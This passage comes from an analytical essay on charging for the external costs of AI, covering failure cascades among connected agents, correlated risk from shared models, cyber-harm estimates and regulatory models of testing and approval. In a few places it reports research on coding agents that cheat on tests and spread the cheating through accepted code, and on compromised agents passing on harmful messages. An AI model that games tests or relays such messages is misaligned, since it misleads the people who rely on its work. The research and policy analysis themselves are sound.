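| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | $90,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | $190,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | $990,000 |

The new system is equally reliable in every row, but its charge is 99 times as high in the last row as in the first because the other systems pass failures on more readily. An error in measuring R can therefore change the charge a great deal. If the regulator knows only that R is between 0.85 and 0.95, the right charge could be anywhere from about $57,000 to $190,000.

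A new system can also pass on failures that started elsewhere, which raises R for everyone. Raising R from 0.80 to 0.81 lengthens the average chain from 5 failures to about 5.3, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lengthens the chain from 50 to 100. The length added by a small increase in R is proportional to 1/(1 − R)², much like the delay that one more job causes on a busy computing cluster. But chains of failure are rare, so it is harder than on a cluster to find the right price in small steps, and a mistake does more harm.

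R can also change without any change to the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) uses the formula R = k × p for a single compromised agent, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader both acts on a harmful message and passes it on. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k rises with each new member. If p is 0.1%, R is 0.9 with 901 agents and reaches 1 with 1,001, even if the last hundred to join are no more careless than the rest.

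Hu and colleagues derive a similar formula for coding agents. Each agent looks at k pieces of earlier code that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it cheats if exactly one of those pieces contains a cheat, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly if none does. While cheating is rare, the share of cheats in the accepted code is multiplied at each step by

R = kθ/u.

If agents look at five pieces of code, θ is 5% and they solve half of their tasks, then R is 0.5 and the cheating dies out. If they work on harder tasks and solve only 20%, R is 1.25 and the cheating spreads, because there is less honest code and cheats make up a larger share of what agents read. Hu and colleagues' experiments gave an estimated R above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the code it read included comments justifying the cheat.

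This supports the warning in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that R must be estimated for each deployment and cannot be inferred from single-step tests. Even a good estimate of the average would misprice most systems, because *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a few agents do most of the spreading.

### Past the threshold

Above R = 1, the number of failures depends on the size of the pool. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model this case with a random network of agents. Both work for the US Federal Reserve but write only for themselves. They stress that all their parameters are illustrative and none comes from a real deployment or market, so their results show how such a system could behave but are not numerical predictions.

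In their model, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the pool, where

S = 1 − e^(−RS).

S is 18% at R = 1.1, 58% at R = 1.5 and 80% at R = 2. It is also the probability that a random failure sets off such an outbreak. In a pool of 10,000 agents, one failure therefore leads to an average of about 10 in total at R = 0.9, about 300 at R = 1.1 and more than 6,000 at R = 2.

As with Kessler syndrome, the marginal harm rises steeply near the threshold and can fall sharply beyond it. If one outbreak has already reached 80% of the agents, a second failure can reach only the few that remain. A charge based on that second failure's harm would be very low when the pool was in its worst condition.

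Dividing the pool of agents can work better than charging for each one. In Nagaraj and Lee's model with R = 2, splitting the agents into 16 isolated blocks cuts the largest outbreak a single failure can cause from 80% of the pool to 5%. An attacker who starts a failure in every block can still reach 80%. Using different models in neighbouring systems also helps if the models don't share faults, because this lowers R itself.

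### Many users of one model

Systems can also fail together without passing anything to each other. In cases of common exposure, many systems depend on one component, so a single fault in it affects them all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such correlated failures among the risks of groups of similar agents.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. They could use separate models that fail independently, or they could all use the same model, which fails for everyone or for no one.

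| | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average total loss in the worst 5% of years | about $17 million | $200 million |

Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more companies does not dilute the second kind of risk. Let M be each company's loss when the shared model fails, p the yearly chance of that failure, and μ the average loss from unrelated causes. In a large pool, the average loss per company in the worst fraction f of years is

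Mp/f + μ,

provided that p is no larger than f. Here this is $1 million × 1% / 5%, or $200,000 per company, however many companies there are. With separate models, the figure is about $17,000 and falls towards $10,000 as the pool grows.

The average loss is the same in both cases, so a charge based only on average losses would give nobody a reason to avoid the shared model. The shared model creates an external cost only if each extra user adds to the others' losses. This could happen if all the affected companies had to wait for the same few engineers to repair their systems.

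Another reason, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, is that an attacker gains more from breaking a model with more users, so each new user makes an attack more likely. If each user adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, the chance with 1,000 users is 1%. One more user exposes each of the other 1,000 to an extra 0.001% chance of losing $1 million, which costs them $10,000 a year in total. This cost rises smoothly with the number of users, so an ordinary charge of about $10,000 a year per user would suit it.

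The charge should still depend on how reliable the model is. If the companies moved from one popular model to ten others that each failed twice as often, their average yearly loss would double. A charge based on market share alone could push customers towards less reliable models.

Agents that use different models can still fail together. Nagaraj and Lee let each agent pass on a share λ of the average behaviour of its peers, which multiplies the average loss by 1/(1 − λ). If this share rises in a crisis, agents with nothing else in common can all do badly at once, and a charge on shared models would not cover that risk. For example, if the average loss would be $10,000 without this influence, a λ of 0.2 in a calm year raises it to $12,500 and a λ of 0.6 in a crisis raises it to $25,000, even in a very large pool.

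### Why companies prevent too few failures

Nagaraj and Lee show that companies spend too little on prevention because they ignore the losses they pass to others. They also show that each company's shortfall is proportional to its reach, which is the total effect of its failures on other companies through every direct and indirect path.

Suppose a company expects to lose $1 million a year if it takes no precautions. Removing a fraction c of this risk costs it $1.25 million × c², so the marginal cost is $2.5 million × c. The company stops at c = 0.4, where the marginal cost equals its own marginal saving of $1 million.

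Now suppose that each of the company's failures has a 20% chance of spreading to each of four other companies. Each company affected would lose as much as the first, and the failure would spread no further. Full prevention would save those four companies $800,000 a year, bringing the total saving to $1.8 million, so the first company should remove 72% of its risk instead of 40%.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a charge could also close this gap, although they conclude that only a compulsory level of prevention, or cutting the connections, can do so. If the company had to pay $8,000 a year for each percentage point of risk it left in place, it would choose 72% and pay $224,000 a year for the remaining 28 points. A company whose failures reach nobody would pay nothing. But to set either the charge or the compulsory level correctly, the regulator would need to know how far every company's failures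 reach.

The paper has a good argument against relying on voluntary agreements. In its model, each company's most profitable choice stays the same whatever the others do, so sharing plans would change nothing unless the companies also signed a binding contract.

### A loss with two causes

Suppose two AI systems, owned by different companies, together cause a loss of $100 million to other people. One system might leak a password that the other uses to shut down a factory. The loss would not occur if either system were absent, so the marginal external cost of each is $100 million. Charging each company that amount would collect $200 million for $100 million of damage.

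Now suppose that each system sends the factory a faulty command, and either command alone would have shut it down. Removing one system would not prevent the shutdown, so the marginal cost of each is zero, and the government collects nothing for the same $100 million of damage.

Shapley division, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, always collects exactly the total loss. Each system pays the amount by which it increases the loss when the systems are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The second system added increases the loss by $100 million if both are needed to cause it, and the first does if either is enough. Each system comes first in half the orders, so each pays $50 million in both cases.

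| | Both systems needed | Either system enough |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal charge on each | $100 million | $0 |
| Total from marginal charges | $200 million | $0 |
| Shapley charge on each | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total from Shapley charges | $100 million | $100 million |

Shapley division looks fairer, but it does not always lead owners to the right decisions, which is the purpose of a corrective charge. Suppose that a $100 million loss requires both systems and that each system earns its owner $60 million. Running both is worth $20 million after the loss, while running only one is worth $60 million. Under marginal charges, each owner would owe $100 million if both stayed, so one withdraws and the other then owes nothing, which is the best outcome. (The regulator has to recalculate the charge after the first withdrawal, or the other owner will withdraw too.) Under Shapley charges of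 $50 million each, both owners still make a profit, so both stay.

If two systems each earn $40 million and either one is enough to cause a $100 million loss, the best outcome is to run neither. While both are running, the marginal charge on each is zero because removing one would not prevent the loss, so both stay and society loses $20 million on net. Under Shapley charges, each owner owes $50 million, which is more than the system earns, so one withdraws. The other then owes the full $100 million and withdraws too.

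Shapley charges can also be too high in this second case. If one system earns $70 million and the other $45 million, running both produces a net gain of $15 million. But the second owner would withdraw to avoid the $50 million charge, and the first would then withdraw too because its own charge would rise to $100 million.

The cheating in Vaid's teams resembles the case in which one cause is enough. Three accepted cheats raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating from 44% to 100%, but one alone raised it to 96%. If two would raise it to between 96% and 100%, removing one of the three would lower the rate by at most 4 points. Shapley division would assign each cheat about 19 points of the 56-point increase.

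The calculation also becomes very demanding with many systems, because the regulator would in principle have to estimate the loss for every combination of them, and twenty systems can form more than a million. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) emphasises that interacting systems can behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts, so tests of single systems offer little help. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers mostly tested their systems in isolation.

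### The first developer of a dangerous capability

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training large models that rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. In their example, the tax on ChatGPT is $1 billion. A commenter objected that AI differs from carbon emissions, where 1,000 motorists do about 1,000 times as much harm as one. The commenter argued that the first company to train a more capable model may add a great deal of risk, while later companies with similar models add less, so charging $1 billion to train another ChatGPT once GPT-5 exists would not change the danger.

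Here too, one cause is enough to produce the loss. Suppose a new capability lets criminals do $100 million of damage a year as soon as any developer releases it. The first release adds the whole $100 million and the second adds nothing, whereas in the cattle example each extra animal did more damage than the last. A charge based on the damage added by the most recent release would therefore be far too low for the first.

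However, charging the first developer for all the harm would be too harsh. If it releases the capability in January and a competitor would have done so in July anyway, the first release adds only six months of harm, or $50 million at a rate of $100 million a year. From July onwards, withdrawing only one of the models would not reduce the harm, so the marginal charge on each would be zero even though the harm continues. Shapley division would instead charge each developer $50 million a year.

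A heavy charge on the first developer may also lead each company to wait for another to go first. If each of two developers would earn $80 million a year, their combined earnings exceed the damage and both should release their systems. But the first would owe $100 million a year until the second released its own, and so might never go ahead.

A later model with the same abilities as an existing one can still add a lot of risk if its weights are public or its safeguards are weaker. The commenter suggested a levy on models that come close to or exceed the most advanced one, based on their number of parameters. That levy would apply to the first developer of a more capable model, but it could miss a smaller model that made an existing capability available to everyone. A charge based on each release's marginal risk could cover both.

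The commenter ultimately preferred requiring permission from an international body, because probably fewer than five companies could lead the field. A tax is most useful when a regulator cannot examine billions of separate decisions. With so few developers, the regulator could examine each one, and it would have to work out the charge case by case anyway.

### Operators that own much of the pool

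Like a satellite operator that owns much of the fleet, a company that runs many of the connected systems already bears part of the harm it causes. In the earlier example with R = 0.8, each chain causes four failures in other systems, at a cost of $4 million. If the company that starts the chain also runs 60% of those systems, it can expect to bear $2.4 million of that cost itself. The charge for a 1% yearly chance of starting a chain should then be 1% of the remaining $1.6 million, or $16,000, instead of $40,000.

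This discount depends on who bears the losses, so an AI developer's market share can be a misleading basis for it. If a developer supplies the model for 60% of the agents but customers run them, the customers bear most of the losses. The developer bears only the refunds or damages it pays and the business it loses when customers leave. It should therefore get a much smaller discount than a company that runs the same agents for its own business.

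The discount also gives operators a reason to merge. If two operators each ran half the pool, each would pay for the harm to the other. If they merged, the new company would pay nothing for harm within the pool. This is correct if the company bears all the losses. But a failure that stops a hospital's agents also hurts patients, and the merged company should still pay for that harm.

### Taxes on systemic risk in banking

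Economists have studied a similar problem among banks, where one bank's failure can bring down others that lent to it. Zlatić, Gabbi and Abraham (2014), in *Reduction of systemic risk by means of Pigouvian taxation*, simulated a tax on banks that pays into a common rescue fund. Using networks built from Italian money-market data, they found that a small tax could substantially reduce the risk of a chain of failures. The tax lowered the banks' returns but raised their risk-adjusted returns. *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks* (2014) proposes a tax on transactions instead.

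Nagaraj and Lee describe two established measures of the danger a bank poses to the rest of the system. CoVaR estimates how large the system's losses could become if a particular bank were in distress. SRISK estimates how short of capital a bank would be if the market crashed. Both concern the tail of the distribution, which shows common exposure that an average loss would hide.

Regulators can study banks this way partly because loans and payments leave records. Nagaraj and Lee cite research that found an attack on the five most active banks in the American wholesale payment system would affect about a third of the network by value. An AI regulator would need a comparable map of which systems read each other's output, use the same tools and depend on the same models.

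Money also does more for a failing bank than for a faulty AI system. A rescue fund can stop a chain of bank failures because the banks fail when they run out of money. A payment does not remove a fault that an AI system has copied, although it could fund repairs. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital, the money a bank holds to absorb its losses, partly because some of the harm agents cause cannot be undone. If an agent publishes thousands of people's medical records, a fund can compensate them but cannot make the records private again.

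## Setting the rate when the risk is uncertain and disputed

A regulator can estimate a satellite's risk from its mass, altitude and lifetime, using collision models that engineers can check against decades of tracked debris. An AI model's size and training compute are easy to record, but they do not predict risk as mass and altitude do, because the harm depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their victims defend themselves. Developers and regulators also disagree about the risk, sometimes very widely, and a developer's opinion of the risk affects how it responds to a charge.

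### Estimates in dollars

The most direct attempt to put a price on one model concerns cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated how much extra damage criminals would do each year if anyone could pay to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For each of ten kinds of attack, they calculated

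extra harm = q × N × P × H,

where N is the number of attempts a year without AI, q is the fraction by which AI increases that number, P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds and H is the loss from each success. For phishing they assumed 80 million attempts, a 20% increase, a 12% chance of success and a loss of $10,000, which gives $19.2 billion. The ten kinds together come to $67.9 billion a year.

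The total depends on how much damage cybercrime does without AI, which they put at $500 billion a year but which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also depends on who can use the model:

| Who can use the model | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a paid service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
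| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Anterola and colleagues guessed the differences between the rows. They assumed, for example, that publishing the weights doubles the harm. They acknowledge this and warn against using the figures for release decisions without independent validation.

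A more awkward problem with basing a charge on this method is that most of the bill doesn't depend on the main evidence about the model. That evidence is a test in which an AI agent tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The developer of a model that failed every time would still owe $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks that the test doesn't measure. For the attacks it does measure, Anterola and colleagues also calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances for each stage of an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. Using that figure would cut this part of the bill from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

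The total also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If better defences cancelled half of the extra harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. It also compares a world with the model to a world with no AI, so a charge based on it would be too high for a company whose model only matched existing ones.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cybercrime, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments, using the six-step method of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model expresses risk as an expected yearly loss in dollars and links it to AI's scores on hacking tests. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the missing numbers for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Because collecting their estimates took so long, the researchers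 used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight.

Both panels, one of human experts and one of simulated experts, estimated the added risk in the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimate could be more than ten times as high. The panels largely agreed on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but disagreed on how many attackers there would be, how often they would try and how much damage they would do. A fee based on the human experts' estimate could therefore be ten times as high as one based on the simulated experts' estimate.

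In two of the nine scenarios, current AI seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow. A charge based directly on these results would therefore pay developers even when their AI helped spies. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but argue that publishing them helps experts pinpoint where they disagree.

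Better data would help, but little of it is public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count the large financial firms that suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks, but no public source had complete figures. A search of an incident database found one clear case in the year to October 2024 and two in the following year, far too few to calibrate a fee.

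The only estimates available for the worst risks are opinions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as losses above $100 billion or more than a million deaths. Multiplying 21.5% by $100 billion gives $21.5 billion, but this figure would be a poor tax base because it covers the whole industry and a catastrophe could cost far more than $100 billion. The same biological attack could also count under two of the survey's 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

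Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons but produced no figure. Biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no baseline to multiply, and no established test covers the whole process of making and using such a weapon.

### Developers' own ratings

Developers publish risk ratings for their models, but the ratings are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring how much they differ. OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber risk, High and Critical, and Critical could be twice as bad as High or a thousand times as bad. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm "at severe scale" and gives no amount. A regulator would have to make up the amounts of harm to turn these ratings into fees.

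The ratings also differ between companies. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, after the model completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 but received no such rating, because Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber category. A fee on models rated High would have applied to GPT-5.5 but not to Mythos Preview, which completed the attack more often.

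Basing the charge on the ratings might also make developers less honest when they rate their models. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category. If that rating had cost OpenAI a billion dollars, it would have had a strong reason not to assign it until it had such evidence.

### A release decision with numbers

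A developer may think the regulator's estimate of the risk is much too high. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement over two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or beta test it, which means releasing it to a limited group to learn how harmful it is. In the second, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it. Each user adds a little to the harm that the whole population suffers.

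In an example that follows their model, a system has a million possible users, each of whom would pay $100 per period for it. The regulator estimates that each user costs other people $150 per period. Good test results would lower the estimate to $20 and bad results would raise it to $280, and the regulator considers the two equally likely.

Without a test, the system should stay off the market, because each user would cause an expected net loss of $50. But if a test gives good results, releasing the system to everyone yields $80 million in the second period. Before the test, this is worth half as much, or $40 million, because the results might be bad. Larger tests are more likely to produce an answer. In this example, the chance of getting one is the square root of the fraction of the population that takes part.

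| Users in the test | Expected net loss during the test | Chance of an answer | Expected gain from the answer | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $2 million | 20% | $8 million | $6 million |
| 160,000 | $8 million | 40% | $16 million | $8 million |
| 518,000 | $25.9 million | 72% | $28.8 million | $2.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | $50 million | 100% | $40 million | −$10 million |

The best test has 160,000 users. Guerreiro and colleagues' general formula for the best size is

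m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ, the number of users that guarantees an answer. N is the population, and α sets how quickly the chance of an answer rises with the size of the test. Λ is the expected gain from an answer, per member of the population, divided by the net loss from each test user. In the example, κ = N = 1,000,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 40/50 = 0.8, so m is 0.4² × 1,000,000, or 160,000. (The two periods count equally here. If the future mattered less, Λ and the test would be smaller.)

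### Liability and an optimistic developer

A developer that bears none of the harm and faces no regulation releases the system to everyone at once and earns $100 million. Under liability, a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs expects to pay $150 for every $100 it earns, so it faces the same gains and losses as society and chooses the test with 160,000 users. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that liability leads to the best outcome whenever developers and society hold the same beliefs.

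Now suppose that the developer is 90% sure that the results would be good. It then expects each user to do $46 of harm, which is 90% of $20 plus 10% of $280. It expects a profit of $54 per user after paying damages, and releases the system to everyone. By the regulator's estimate, society can now expect to lose $10 million instead of gaining $8 million. Liability makes the developer pay in full if it turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't make the developer expect to be wrong. (The developer may also be unable to pay, which makes the problem worse.)

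### What an ex ante charge has to allow for

A charge set in advance can use the regulator's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such charges also fail, because the right amount depends on the developer's private beliefs, but their conclusion applies less broadly than it first appears.

In the second period, the charge is easy to set if the developer bears none of the harm. After good results, the regulator charges $20 per user, and the developer pays it and releases the system. After bad results, the regulator charges $280, and the developer withdraws. The developer's opinion of the risk makes no difference, because it only compares the charge with its $100 of revenue.

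If the developer bears some of the harm, the regulator should add a correction for how far the developer underestimates its own share. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer suffers no more harm than one household. With a million households, the correction would be about a millionth of the charge. A real developer may lose more, for example if a scandal drives away its customers, and the correction would then matter.

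In the first period, a charge of $150 per user still leads the developer to test the system on too many people. It loses $50 on each person in the test, but because it is 90% sure of good results, it values an answer at $72 million instead of $40 million. It therefore tests the system on 518,000 people, more than three times the best number. Its overconfidence about the question the test is meant to answer makes it too willing to impose harm on others to confirm its view.

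A charge of $190 per test user would bring this developer's test back to 160,000 users. But for a developer who agreed with the regulator, the right charge is $150, and $190 would shrink the test to about 49,000 users. The regulator can't tell which kind a developer is. If it asks, an optimist has good reason to pretend to be pessimistic and pay the lower rate.

### Testing followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users directly. The regulator allows a test with up to 160,000 people, then approves a full release or orders a withdrawal, depending on the results. Every developer in their model wants to sell at least that many licences, so the test has the right size whatever the developer believes.

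Testing products on a limited scale before wider release has precedents. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on limited numbers of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted similar schemes. Anthropic also chose to restrict the release of Mythos Preview before offering it more widely. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this as the kind of voluntary testing their economic model predicts. However, a company confident that its AI model was safe would have had much less reason to restrict its release, and compulsory testing is mainly for such companies.

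A regulator could also limit the number of users in the test and charge for deployment afterwards. In the example, a limit of 160,000 users followed by a charge of $20 or $280 leads to the same outcome as testing followed by approval. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on a charge to decide how much testing to do, but a much weaker one against charging for deployment after the test.

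### How far the result reaches

The regulator still needs almost every number in the table. To set the limit at 160,000, it has to know what the system is worth to users, how harmful it might be and how quickly a test would reveal the answer. It only avoids having to know the developer's beliefs. That is useful, but the regulator still has to produce a believable estimate.

Guerreiro and colleagues also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right that good results are 90% likely, releasing the system immediately would be worth $126 million over the two periods. The limited test would be worth about $37 million, because it is often inconclusive and the regulator then keeps the system off the market. So the case for the limit depends on the regulator judging the risk better than the developer, or at least more neutrally.

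Beta tests are also bad at finding rare disasters. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance per period of causing a $100 million loss. The expected harm is then $100 per user, enough to cancel the whole benefit. Yet a test with 160,000 users has an 85% chance of passing without a disaster. The test users also may not include any criminals. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system do harm, is better suited to such risks. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their model.

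In their model, the developer also earns everything the system is worth to its users. This assumption matters if the regulator uses a charge. Suppose a system is worth $100 to each user and does $80 of harm per user, but the developer can collect only $60 from each. An $80 charge per user would stop a release that is worth $20 per user to society, while an approval rule would allow it. A developer that gives its weights away has no revenue to cover the charge.

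Guerreiro and colleagues treat a release that nobody can reverse, such as published weights, as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so testing has no value. The regulator should then allow the release only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. In practice, a developer could test the model by first offering it as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if that went well. This test would miss the harm from people who remove a published model's safeguards.

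### When taxes and liability beat bans

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to taxes and liability. In his model, firms choose between two rival technologies, either of which may prove harmful, and scientists choose which one to improve. Under certain assumptions about how research succeeds, a tax equal to the expected harm leads both groups to make the best choices. The main difference from Guerreiro and colleagues is that everyone in Gans's model starts with the same estimate of the risk.

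He doubts that governments would tax a technology on suspicion alone, so he compares rules that apply only when there is evidence of actual harm. Suppose that each improvement makes a technology worth another $10 million to a firm, and that a harmful technology does $12 million of damage to others. Technology A has proved harmful, but scientists have improved it twice, so it is worth $20 million, or $8 million after subtracting the damage. They have improved technology B only once, and it has a 40% chance of being harmful. It is worth $10 million minus $4.8 million of expected damage, or $5.2 million, so the firm should choose A.

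| Rule | Firm's expected gain from A | Firm's expected gain from B | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on technologies that have proved harmful | Not allowed | $10 million | B |
| Tax on technologies that have proved harmful | $8 million | $10 million | B |
| Liability, up to what the technology is worth | $8 million | $6 million | A |
| Tax on expected harm | $8 million | $5.2 million | A |

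Liability does better than the tax on proven harm because the firm must also consider damage that B might do later. The tax is at least as good as the ban on use, and it is better if B has also proved harmful, since the ban would then stop firms from using either technology however much scientists improved them. A ban on research is the worst of the options Gans compared, because it stops scientists from improving A but lets firms keep using the old version, which does more harm than good.

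This ranking holds only if the harm is moderate. If a harmful technology did more than $20 million of damage, even the improved version of A would not be worth using, and Gans agrees that the case for a ban would be stronger.

It also depends on the firm and the regulator agreeing about the risk. If the firm thinks B has only a 10% chance of being harmful, it expects to gain $9 million from B under liability and chooses it over A. The tax on expected harm still leads to the right choice, because it is based on the regulator's estimate. Gans contradicts Guerreiro and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest, because liability works well when firms judge the risk about as accurately as the regulator does and badly when they are too optimistic.

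### Whether waiting teaches anything

Another option is to adopt the technology slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that when society can learn about the risks over time, adoption should be gradual and usually speed up later. They also found that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when it is improving faster. A more productive technology brings larger benefits, but a disaster would also do more damage.

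In their model, knowledge about the risk arrives over time, whether or not people use the technology, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it comes only from use. In the earlier example, waiting achieves nothing if only use reveals the risk. If researchers could instead discover the true risk in a laboratory during the first period, waiting would be worth $40 million, compared with $8 million for the best test.

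AI probably has risks of both kinds. Researchers can study whether a model knows how to make a toxin without releasing it, but they can't easily predict how millions of people will come to depend on a chatbot. A charge could slow adoption by starting high and falling as evidence of safety accumulates. But Acemoglu and Lensman found that a single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, so a hospital and a games company might need different schedules.

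### A payment that uses private knowledge

A developer may be optimistic because it knows something the regulator doesn't. In that case, replacing its judgement with the regulator's throws away useful information. Andrei and Garlappi designed a payment that tries to keep it. Their scheme rewards useful actions, such as spending on security. Each firm receives

(a − A) × p(Ω),

where a is the firm's own action, A is the average action and p is a price that depends on Ω, a public measure of how things turned out. A firm that does less than average pays instead of receiving money.

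Suppose that three companies spend $12 million, $10 million and $8 million on protecting a shared network. If the year goes badly, the price might be 0.5, so the third company, which spent $2 million less than average, would pay the first $1 million. If the year goes well, the price might be 0.1, and it would pay $200,000. The payments always sum to zero. A company with private evidence of a coming attack expects a high price and spends more, without telling anyone what it knows. For harmful activities, such as excessive investment in an AI race, the price becomes negative and firms that do more than average pay.

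Andrei and Garlappi prove that this does better than a charge based only on public information. But they assume so many firms that none can affect the average or the outcome, which is not true of the few companies that build the most advanced models. The scheme also depends on firms' private information being useful on average. A developer that is simply overconfident will expect a low price and do too much, as it would under liability.

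Guerreiro and colleagues similarly favour payments after the fact if developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risk, and testing with approval if they disagree strongly. The evidence from AI so far is mixed, because developers know more about their own models than regulators do but also profit from believing that those models are safe.

### A price or a limit

Even a regulator that has settled on an estimate of the risk must choose between setting a price and setting a quantity. If the regulator knew exactly how much each deployment was worth to developers, the two would have the same effect. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which is better when the regulator doesn't know.

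Let c be how fast the benefit of one more deployment falls as the number rises, and b how fast the harm from one more deployment rises. The regulator is also unsure how valuable deployments are in general, and σ² is the variance of that uncertainty. The expected advantage of a charge over a limit is then

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²).

A charge is better if c is larger than b, and a limit is better if b is larger than c.

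Suppose the regulator expects 50 deployments to be best. Each is equally likely to prove worth $10 million more or $10 million less than the regulator thought, so σ² is 100. Let c be $1 million per deployment. A charge set to produce 50 deployments will then lead to 60 if they prove more valuable and 40 if they prove less valuable.

| | Harm rises slowly (b = 0.25) | Harm rises steeply (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
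| Best number of deployments | 42 or 58 | 48 or 52 |
| Number under a charge | 40 or 60 | 40 or 60 |
| Number under a limit | 50 | 50 |
| Expected loss from using a charge | $2.5 million | $160 million |
| Expected loss from using a limit | $40 million | $10 million |

If harm rises slowly as deployments increase, the number of deployments should vary a lot with their value, which a charge allows. A limit is better suited to harm that rises steeply, because the number should then hardly change and a limit holds it fixed.

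Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula. If the harm turns out to be higher than the regulator thought, developers behave the same way as before under either a tax or a limit, so both are wrong by the same amount. Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is therefore does not by itself favour a limit.

It does matter if the most valuable systems are also the most harmful, which is plausible for AI because the same skill can find a security flaw for a defender or a criminal. A charge then lets developers expand most when the harm is greatest. The advantage of a charge falls by the covariance of value and harm, divided by c. If deployments that prove $10 million more valuable also do $5 million more harm each, the covariance is 50 and the charge's advantage falls by $50 million. In the first column of the table, this turns a $37.5 million advantage into a $12.5 million disadvantage.

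Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a limit because the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Weitzman's reason for a limit, that each extra unit does much more harm than the last, doesn't apply in their model because every extra user does the same amount of harm.

Thresholds are an extreme case of steep damage. Suppose that harm rises slowly up to 55 deployments but the 56th would cause a $1 billion loss, as might happen in a group of connected systems close to the point where failures spread without end. A charge alone leads to 60 deployments half the time, for an expected loss of about $500 million. A limit of 50 avoids this and costs less than $40 million in missed opportunities. Combining a charge with a limit of 55 reduces the expected loss to just over $1 million, because the number of deployments can fall when they are worth less but cannot cross the threshold. To set that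 limit, the regulator has to know where the threshold is, and if it could be anywhere between 45 and 65, the safe limit is 45.

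## Harm to the public, and losses larger than a developer can pay

Satellite operators mostly endanger one another, so an orbital-use fee could raise the value of their own industry. When an AI company's model helps a criminal steal from someone's bank account, other AI companies are usually unharmed. Charging for that harm would therefore make the AI industry less valuable, even if society as a whole benefited.

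Suppose that a group of companies earns $100 million a year from an activity that does $150 million of harm, and that a charge equal to the harm puts a stop to it. Society gains $50 million whoever was suffering, but the companies' share of the gain varies a great deal:

| Who bore the harm | Companies' gain | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The companies | $50 million | $0 |
| Half each | −$25 million | $75 million |
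| The public | −$100 million | $150 million |

The companies would favour this charge only if they bore more than two thirds of the harm. AI companies probably bear a much smaller share. Faivre and Cen find that AI's harms generally fall on people who did not cause them, such as households near data centres, artists whose work trained a model and people whose private data leaks.

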